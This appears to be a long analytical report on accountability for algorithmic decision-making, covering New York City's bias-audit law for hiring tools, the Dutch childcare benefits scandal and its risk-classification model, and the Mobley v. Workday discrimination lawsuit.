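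An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records to the pool, but the rule sets no minimum share. The department also allows employers to pool records for different types of job. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted, and could not identify the job in 62% of audits. They thought the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses.

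Allowing pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for a useful audit. The city could still allow it while requiring employers to publish their own figures beside the pooled ones.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors leave out applicants whose race or sex they do not know. In another example in the rule, a résumé-screening tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, an impact ratio of 84%. According to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be 51%. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 127%.

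Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below four-fifths. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still enough to make many clean results doubtful.

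### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

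Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no audit on its website and an outsider cannot tell whether it is complying with the law. The employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the definition. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a bad result private. The researchers therefore do not conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

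The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's other employers. A bigger problem is that even a search of every employer's website would not show how many employers needed an audit.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish bad audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below four-fifths. They suspected that employers were withholding bad results, and knew of one that had taken down a report with low ratios without explaining why.

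### Auditors' experience

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Wright and colleagues report from these interviews that several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, and that auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Auditors have some interest in saying this because they sell audits, but they had also seen results that the public had not.

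Much of the auditors' work was getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some resisted handing them over. One auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

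The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some advised clients on how to reduce bias, while others thought such advice would compromise their independence. Some employers had assigned the audit to another of their departments. Despite these problems, most of the auditors approved of the law's aims, and one told the researchers that later efforts could not improve without a first attempt.

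### What the published audits revealed

One argument for the law is that it has made some unfavourable results public. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below four-fifths. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so a law that required only a comparison of men and women would have revealed none of them. Employers do not have to publish such figures for human recruiters.

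The 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. If 2.3% of ratios were low, and each were independent of the others, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough guide because the ratios are not independent, but it shows that the 53% is weaker evidence of widespread discrimination than it sounds, especially as small categories can produce low ratios by chance.

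The law may also have changed what some employers do. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on how the employer chose among them instead.

### Complaints that did not arrive

An applicant who suspects that an employer has skipped the audit or the notice can complain to the department online or through 311, the city's general telephone line. The department asks for the name and type of the tool. Applicants usually know these only if the employer has disclosed them, so those who were given no notice are likely to have little to report. When Wright and colleagues published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints.

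In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311 about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm conducts bias audits under the law, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They also report that the number of complaints was "extremely low" and that the department had not looked into why. Because most of the test calls never reached the department, the low number of complaints is no evidence that employers were complying.

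The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the posting of results. Although these violations were not proven, the difference suggests the department's review was superficial. Its staff had not used their own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither count covers companies that published none.

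Wright and colleagues had thought that the department relied on complaints because the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. The department said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources.

### What the city has changed since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and closer checks of published audits. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because the law makes such evidence very hard to obtain.

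By August 2026 the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed three grounds for complaint and let people file online without an account. It still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

The department has since become better equipped to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine appeared at a City Council hearing in October, as the administration was promising to enforce existing laws on AI. The council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect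 employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), but none of these changes alters what an audit has to measure.

### What stricter rules could and could not repair

Many of the law's weaknesses come from its drafting. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits cover more protected groups and that employers submit them in a standard format to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. Groves and colleagues propose that vendors share responsibility with employers. The city could also require every employer to declare which screening software it uses, including any it considers exempt, so that a missing audit would be easier to interpret. It could also replace the median score with the cut-off that the employer applies.

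Whether to set a pass mark is harder to decide. It would stop an employer from publishing a very low ratio and continuing to use the tool. But it would also give employers a stronger motive to choose favourable records or declare their tools exempt, so it would need strict rules on data and an agency able to check compliance. Some fair tools would also fail by chance unless the pass mark allowed for the size of each category.

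Other problems would remain under any audit law. Some applicants will not state their race or disability, some categories will be too small to compare, and employers will rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

An impact ratio also cannot show whether an employer can justify a gap. In New York, the courts and the city's Commission on Human Rights decide that question, and the department refers any complaint of discrimination to the Commission.

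## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: appeals that did not correct the system

For years, many Dutch parents went to court after the tax authority stopped their childcare benefits and demanded the money back. The courts mostly upheld the demands. In *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

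The benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of childcare, depending on income. The authority pays it in advance and checks entitlement later, so a parent who fails a check can owe money she has already spent.

### All or nothing

A hypothetical parent has childcare costs of €15,000 a year, of which the benefit covers 80%. She receives €12,000 and should pay the other €3,000 herself, but she can prove that she paid only €2,700. Under the authority's approach until 2019, a shortfall like this could reduce her entitlement for the whole year to zero, and she would have to repay the full €12,000. A proportional calculation would give her 80% of the €14,700 she can account for, which is €11,760, so she would have to repay €240.

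The law contained no general hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for disputes of this kind, had recommended one in 2004. According to the inquiry, the cabinet refused because the authority would have to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding the clause anyway but dropped the idea.

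Parents also could not get a payment plan if officials attributed their debt to "intent or gross negligence". By 2013, staff in the benefits department had concluded that cancelling a year's benefit over the smallest shortfall was disproportionate, but their plan to treat such cases differently was never carried out.

### The risk-classification model

The all-or-nothing rule determined how much a parent lost after a check, and a learned model helped determine who was checked. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that scored applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see what had raised the scores.

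According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority introduced the model in 2013 and included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its risk factors. Non-Dutch applicants got higher risk scores. This is much closer to disparate treatment than anything in Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose designers had left nationality out.

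Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a list of questions and answers on the report, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal.

### Nationality outside the model

The Dutch Data Protection Authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), found three violations in how the tax authority handled applicants' nationality. Only one concerned the model. The tax authority had also used nationality in its searches for organised fraud and kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the tax authority should have erased these records in January 2014, because a second nationality does not affect entitlement to the benefit. The regulator imposed fines totalling €2.75 million, and increased two of the three because it considered the processing discriminatory.

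It later fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist, the FSV, which held information on at least 244,273 people between 2013 and 2020. Officials had consulted this list when building risk models and deciding on fines for people in debt, so the effects of the lists and the models are hard to separate completely.

Many families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In 2013 the authority set up teams, known by the Dutch abbreviation CAF, to pursue agencies it suspected of helping clients cheat. The teams treated each agency's clients as a group. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming that about 80% of such a group were cheating, and accepted that they would also harm honest parents.

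Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives odds ratios for several of these practices, comparing childcare benefit recipients of foreign descent with all other recipients.

| Practice | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF investigation | 16.10 | Not available |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

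Equinet reads these ratios as how many times more likely people of foreign descent were to be affected, which is roughly right only for rare events. If the model selected 2% of other parents in 2014, a ratio of 8.39 means it selected about 15% of parents of foreign descent, or seven times the rate. If it selected 20% of other parents, it would have selected 68% of those of foreign descent, or a little over three times the rate.

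The ratio is highest for the CAF investigations, where officials chose the targets without a score, so removing the model would still have left a large disparity. The table does not show how much of the model's own disparity came from the nationality factor and how much from features such as income or the size of the benefit. It is also uncertain how many of the ruined families the model had selected. The inquiry could not determine this because its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality.

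### One parent's objection and appeal

Suppose the invented parent used an agency that a CAF team was investigating. The authority writes to say that it is stopping her benefit and to ask for evidence. She sends her contract, invoices and bank statements. Months later, the authority sends a second letter setting her benefit for the year at zero because she has not shown that she is entitled to it. The letter does not mention the agency, a score or her nationality. Parents in this position often could not find out which document was missing.

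She first files an objection with the same authority. The official handling it looks at the evidence of what she paid and finds the €300 gap. If she guesses that the problem is a missing invoice, she may spend this stage proving something nobody disputes.

She then appeals to a district court, where the judge relies largely on the file the authority compiled. The inquiry found that in several cases the authority let the outcome it wanted influence what information it released, including in court files, so documents arrived late, incomplete or not at all. The judge might not see everything she sent, or the investigation that led to the check.

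A complete file would have helped her with the first problem more than the second. The court had to decide whether she had proved her costs and payments and, if she had not, how much she owed. How officials had selected her for a check affected neither question, because a discriminatory check can still find a real shortfall. She could have won by finding proof of the last €300, but the court would not have learned from it why so many of her neighbours were also in court.

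Her last resort was the Council of State, whose earlier rulings had already settled that she must repay everything.

### Why the courts upheld the repayments

Under the statute, a parent owed the reclaimed sum in full, and the Council of State took this to mean that neither the authority nor a judge could reduce it. District judges usually followed this interpretation. Drawing on the courts' own reviews, Bolhuis (2021) reports in *Mens of computer*, an article on the rule of law and automation, that most administrative judges saw little room for a milder approach, even when they thought the outcome disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict interpretation.

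The judges could argue that making exceptions would amount to rewriting the law, because Parliament had knowingly passed it without a hardship clause. But on 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach without waiting for Parliament to change the statute. From then on, as Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues explain in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, the authority had to respect proportionality when it set, reclaimed or reduced the benefit. Because the Council made this change under the existing statute, the law very probably allowed it earlier too. The inquiry also concluded that the law did not strictly require the harsh practice, which the courts had helped to sustain for years.

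The timing makes it hard to credit the appeals with the change. According to the inquiry's chronology, the government decided to move to proportional calculation before the Council of State ruled. By then the scandal had been in the news for more than a year.

### The Council of State's account of its own role

Van Ettekoven (2021), then president of the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), responded to the inquiry in a law journal within a month, a step he called exceptional. Judges do not normally comment on their own rulings. The division then spent most of 2021 reviewing its cases and published the results in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*. It concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier. The legal news site Advocatie reported in *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* that the division admitted it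 had struggled with the strict line and taken half measures. The division apologised to the parents: "We should have offered these parents better legal protection."

The division also drew lessons about procedure. Its judges should examine more critically whether the information they get from a public body is correct and complete. Where the parties are very unequal, they should help the citizen, if necessary by investigating the facts themselves. They should also argue more among themselves, especially about outcomes that trouble them.

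These changes would probably have helped the hypothetical parent, since a more active judge might have asked the authority which payment was missing and what else it held. But the judge would still have been investigating one family's payments, and finding discrimination in the selection required asking who else the authority was checking.

### How the pattern came out

The Council of State heard many appeals from parents who had to repay a full year's benefit, and some judges evidently saw the hardship but took it to be the effect of the law. They could not see in the same way how officials chose their targets, because parents with no problem never came to court, and those who did came one at a time with arguments about their own invoices.

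From 2014, the lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents who had all lost their benefits and had all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, which her husband ran. She could therefore see that the authority had stopped their benefits as a group, and she kept raising this for years.

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of one of the agency's parents. That month Sandra Palmen, the benefits department's senior legal specialist, wrote a memo in which she strongly criticised the authority's treatment of the group and advised compensation. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The authority did not correct its practice, even though an individual appeal had succeeded and an official had understood what it meant for the other parents.

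The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against public bodies, published a report on several hundred of the families that August. The inquiry found that officials regarded the affair as an isolated case that they had already resolved. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, but the answers Parliament received were repeatedly late, incomplete or wrong. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained and published internal documents. In November 2019 an advisory committee concluded that the authority had been institutionally biased against the Eindhoven parents, and by March 2020 further reports had shown that the problem went well beyond them.

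All of these people could compare several families' cases or had documents about the group. A count of appeals might have revealed the problem sooner, but only if someone had recorded which agency each parent used or where they came from. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

### Compensation by the end of 2025

The government promised every victim a lump sum of at least €30,000 under a scheme that accompanied its formal reply to the inquiry, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). It had expected several thousand victims. The latest full set of official figures comes from the Ministerie van Financiën's February progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), and the state secretary's answers to MPs in March, Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

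| Position at 31 December 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who had applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award, before claims for additional damage | €40,418 |
| Children paid under a separate scheme | 115,368 |
| Objections received | 19,903 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Total spent since 2020 | About €6.9 billion |
| Total budget | €11.3 billion |

About 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum. Awards to parents account for only about €1.7 billion of the spending. The rest includes debt relief, the schemes for children and former partners, help from municipalities and the cost of running the operation.

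Parents again had to fight for decisions, this time from the recovery organisation. It did a quick first check of each application and a full review later. It recognised 14,805 parents as victims only after the full review, about a third of all recognised victims. Another 92 gained recognition only by objecting. Parents could also go to court if a decision took too long, and judges set the organisation a deadline 17,937 times. According to the Tweede Kamer, it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five.

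Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim for additional damage, such as illness or a lost career. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the government had settled 3,300 claims. Most parents choose to tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out the damage with them. In September it was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of the recovery. By October the government expected to miss the target, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) puts the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million.

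The State's compensation costs may still grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one victim. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the ruling to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The government knows of more than 120,000 children of recognised parents and their partners, and the existing scheme pays each child at most €10,000.

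### Who counts as a victim

Mass compensation was supposed to spare parents another fight over missing documents, but it may have included too many people. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents had not been victims, as summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had counted parents as victims if the authority stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Successive state secretaries kept the recovery staff from using records of these letters because they assumed the records were incomplete. Government auditors have since found the records accurate.

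NRC relied on internal memos and seven sources close to the operation. The ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. In its progress report, the ministry accepts that the records are reliable and that ignoring them may affect the lawfulness of the payments. If the figure is right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have qualified under the government's test. Some of them may still have suffered in ways the test did not cover.

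The number of recognised victims is a poor measure of discrimination, because parents qualified based on how the authority had treated them, whatever their origin. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, has ruled on only 31 individual complaints of racial discrimination. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the College found indirect discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three. Very few parents have brought this question to a body prepared to examine the selection itself, but those who did nearly always won.

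### Whether an audit of the model would have prevented the harm

A fairly simple audit in 2013 would have found that the model used nationality, since the auditor would only have had to read the list of risk factors. If the records had included descent, a comparison of selection rates would also have shown a disparity as large as the one in 2014. An audit could have stopped the most blatant discrimination in the model if the authority had acted on the findings.

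It would have done much less about the repayments. Suppose the authority checks 800 of 10,000 families of foreign descent and 200 of 10,000 others, and in each group it finds a shortfall like the invented parent's in half of the families it checks.

| | Foreign descent, families who must repay | Others, families who must repay | Total reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased selection, all-or-nothing rule | 400 | 100 | €6,000,000 |
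| Equal selection, all-or-nothing rule | 250 | 250 | €6,000,000 |
| Biased selection, proportional rule | 400 | 100 | €120,000 |

If an auditor had persuaded the authority to check 500 families in each group, the selection would have been fair, but 500 families would still have owed €12,000 each. The proportional rule would have cut the total owed by 98%, but families of foreign descent would still have faced four times as many checks as the other group.

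The strict rule could also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because an auditor would probably have treated the authority's decisions as the true outcomes. The auditor would then have counted the hypothetical parent's application as incorrect because of the missing €300, and the model's flag on it as a success.

A good auditor would arguably have checked what happened to families after they were flagged. Following a few hundred of them through to their repayments would have quickly exposed the all-or-nothing rule. But such an audit would have had to go well beyond the model, and the CAF teams would have needed a separate audit. It is also unclear whether the authority would have acted on the findings, since its staff had told it in 2013 that the rule was disproportionate.

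## Mobley v. Workday: from one applicant's complaint to evidence about many

Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, complained about more than 100 refusals at once, whereas the Dutch parents each contested one family's payments. He had applied to many employers in different industries, but always through software from Workday, a company that sells personnel systems. Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Nearly four years after he sued, no court has decided whether they do, and the two sides are still arguing over the data that might show it.

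### What a rejected applicant could see

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations, which Judge Rita Lin had to accept as true when she decided whether the case could go ahead. Mobley has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he met the requirements of the jobs he applied for. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and had a rejection by 1:50.

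A rejection at that hour suggests that software sent it, but not that the software had learned to discriminate. An employer can set its system to reject everyone who lacks a particular licence, and the system will send those rejections instantly at any time of night.

The number of Mobley's refusals is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer, fewer than one applicant in 2,000 would be refused 100 times in a row. But if the chance were 1%, which is plausible for jobs with a hundred applicants each, more than a third of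 applicants would be refused 100 times in a row without any discrimination.

Mobley could not see whether an employer had turned on Workday's AI features, what score they gave him, who else had applied or who got the job. He knew that his résumé contained possible proxies, since Morehouse suggests his race and sex, and his 1995 graduation his age. He could not know whether or how the software used them. Some language models in the résumé experiments favoured graduates of historically Black colleges.

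### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and he sued in February 2023. Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately explained why a software vendor should answer for hiring decisions, or which practice had caused a disparity. She let him amend it, and he added details of his applications and rejections.

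The second version succeeded in part. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and in July 2024 Judge Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to sort applicants by birthdate and reject the older ones, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools help choose which applicants to reject.

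At the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer that didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. In that case, nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was.

The District Court also let the disparate-impact claims proceed, although Mobley had no statistics on other applicants. One rejection would not have been enough to infer a disparity. Judge Lin reasoned that more than 100 rejections across many employers resembled a single employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like Mobley, with Workday as the common factor. This was a reasonable basis for letting the case proceed to evidence. It would be a poor basis for deciding the case, because Mobley's own résumé was also common to the applications.

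The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, that would not show it intended them. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of a collective, a group whose members must each choose to join, unlike a class action, which usually includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

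An applicant meets that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or automatically rejected the applicant. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. A low rating could count as a denied recommendation. The judge left the parties to work out whether a fair or even a good rating also counts.

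This preliminary decision applied a lenient standard, under which Mobley only had to make substantial allegations, with some support, that the members had faced a single policy. Four other applicants over 40 submitted declarations that they too had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday with almost no success. Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that some applicants were unqualified. Judge Lin answered that whether the tools disadvantage older applicants is a question about the whole group.

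She also held that the injury was the loss of an equal chance to compete. Even an unqualified applicant can therefore ask the court to stop a discriminatory practice, although damages may depend on qualifications. A trial could decide first whether Workday must change its tools, and later what each person is owed. That order would suit a hidden disparity better than the Dutch appeals did, because the court would examine the shared question before anyone's individual file.

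Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, and that hundreds of millions of people might qualify to join the lawsuit. The judge did not accept the number of alleged victims as a reason not to notify them. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a business that Workday had since bought. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that she gave Workday until 20 August to list the employers using its AI features. The applicants' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), announced a deadline of 7 March 2026 for joining, and more than 15,000 people joined.

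### Comparators, scores and outcomes

The main advantage of a lawsuit over an ordinary appeal is discovery, which lets each side demand relevant evidence from the other and, by subpoena, from outsiders. As a hypothetical example, suppose discovery produced these figures for one employer that used a matching tool.

| | 40 or over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated strong or good | 300 | 500 |
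| Interviewed after a strong or good rating | 60 | 100 |
| Interviewed after a fair or low rating | 35 of 700 | 25 of 500 |
| All interviewed | 95 | 125 |

The impact ratio is 76% for interviews and 60% for good or strong ratings. Recruiters interviewed 20% of the applicants with those ratings and 5% of the others, regardless of age, so the gap in interviews comes from the ratings. Applicants need data on age to find the gap, and ratings as well as interview totals to tell whether the tool or the recruiters caused it. They also need to know which employers had the tool switched on, so they can check whether the gap disappears where it was off.

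Workday and the employers could still try to justify the disparity, but they would have to address the measurements rather than argue that Mobley was just unlucky.

The actual applicants have much less than this. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, though she encouraged everyone to cooperate. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes the refusal to a clause in Workday's contracts under which the employers own the data. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood add that some subpoenaed employers had told the applicants to ask Workday instead.

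| Evidence | Who holds it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers switched on AI features | Workday | Workday had to list those using HiredScore's |
| An applicant's score | Workday, which can look it up with the employer's consent | Workday says there is no evidence that most members were scored |
| Other applicants' records | Stored by Workday, owned by employers | Workday need not produce them; applicants have subpoenaed employers |
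| Applicants' ages | Employers, at least through graduation dates | Absent from the data disclosed, according to Workday |
| Workday's tests for bias | Workday | Protected by legal privilege |
| Make-up of Workday's own workforce | Workday | Workday must produce its official reports |

Judge Beeler found Workday's bias-test data privileged because the company's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted it to a regulator. Workday did not lose the privilege by mentioning in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. A vendor can therefore advertise its audits and keep the results from people who say the product discriminated against them. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend that lawyers direct bias tests.

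Because of the privilege, an audit that found a problem would not necessarily help anyone to challenge it. There is a fair argument for the privilege, since companies might test less if they feared their tests would become evidence. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday did have to produce historical data underlying its audits. That data may be of limited use, because in a discovery order of May 2025 the District Court accepted Workday's statement that no data existed on which groups people belonged to in the records it had used to evaluate its models for bias.

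The workforce reports are relevant because Workday uses its own tools to hire. They will show whom it employs but not who applied, so they are a poor substitute for the missing comparators. The EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop collecting such reports, so later applicants may not have even this evidence.

### Workday's reply

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". If true, this is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact, because graduation dates and long employment histories can serve as proxies for age.

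In September 2026 the applicants asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that employers' recruiters decide whom to reject, that the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. If so, a disparity at one employer may reveal little about another, and the "single policy" that justified the collective may not exist.

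Workday also points out that the applicants' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. More than four in five of these employers therefore cannot have rejected anyone because of the features, which makes the number of refusals much weaker evidence against them. This does not show that the features are fair, because declarations from unsuccessful applicants cannot be used to tell whether older people did worse where the features were on.

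According to Workday, the applicants' own expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery did not include it. In 2025 Judge Lin had expected graduation years to substitute for missing ages. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case, reports that in January 2026 she said evidence indicated the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes and dissolves the collective, each applicant would have to continue alone, with roughly the information Mobley had at the start.

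### Disparate-impact law after the federal retreat

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The federal government withdrew further from the theory with the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the vote to rescind the four-fifths rule.

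But the Justice Department's legal opinions do not bind judges, and an applicant can still file a charge, receive notice of the right to sue and go to court, as Mobley did after the EEOC dismissed his charge. Applicants have lost a publicly funded investigator with the power to demand an employer's records, though some of what they have lost was rarely available in this field. The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order the agency had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI.

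Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin held that applicants can sue too. She relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding interpretation, which she found persuasive though not binding. The EEOC could change that interpretation, which would weaken part of the basis for her ruling. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question before the case ends, so it remains unsettled in California and the other western states. Even where applicants can sue, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity under Title VII.

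These are the positions of the claims against Workday.

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact by race (Title VII) | Continues; class certification undecided |
| Disparate impact by age | Continues; Workday seeks to dissolve the collective |
| Disparate impact by disability | Continues; class certification undecided |
| California civil rights law | Continues after a ruling in June 2026 |
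| Intentional discrimination by race or age | Dismissed, unless new evidence emerges |
| Liability as an employment agency | Dismissed for good |

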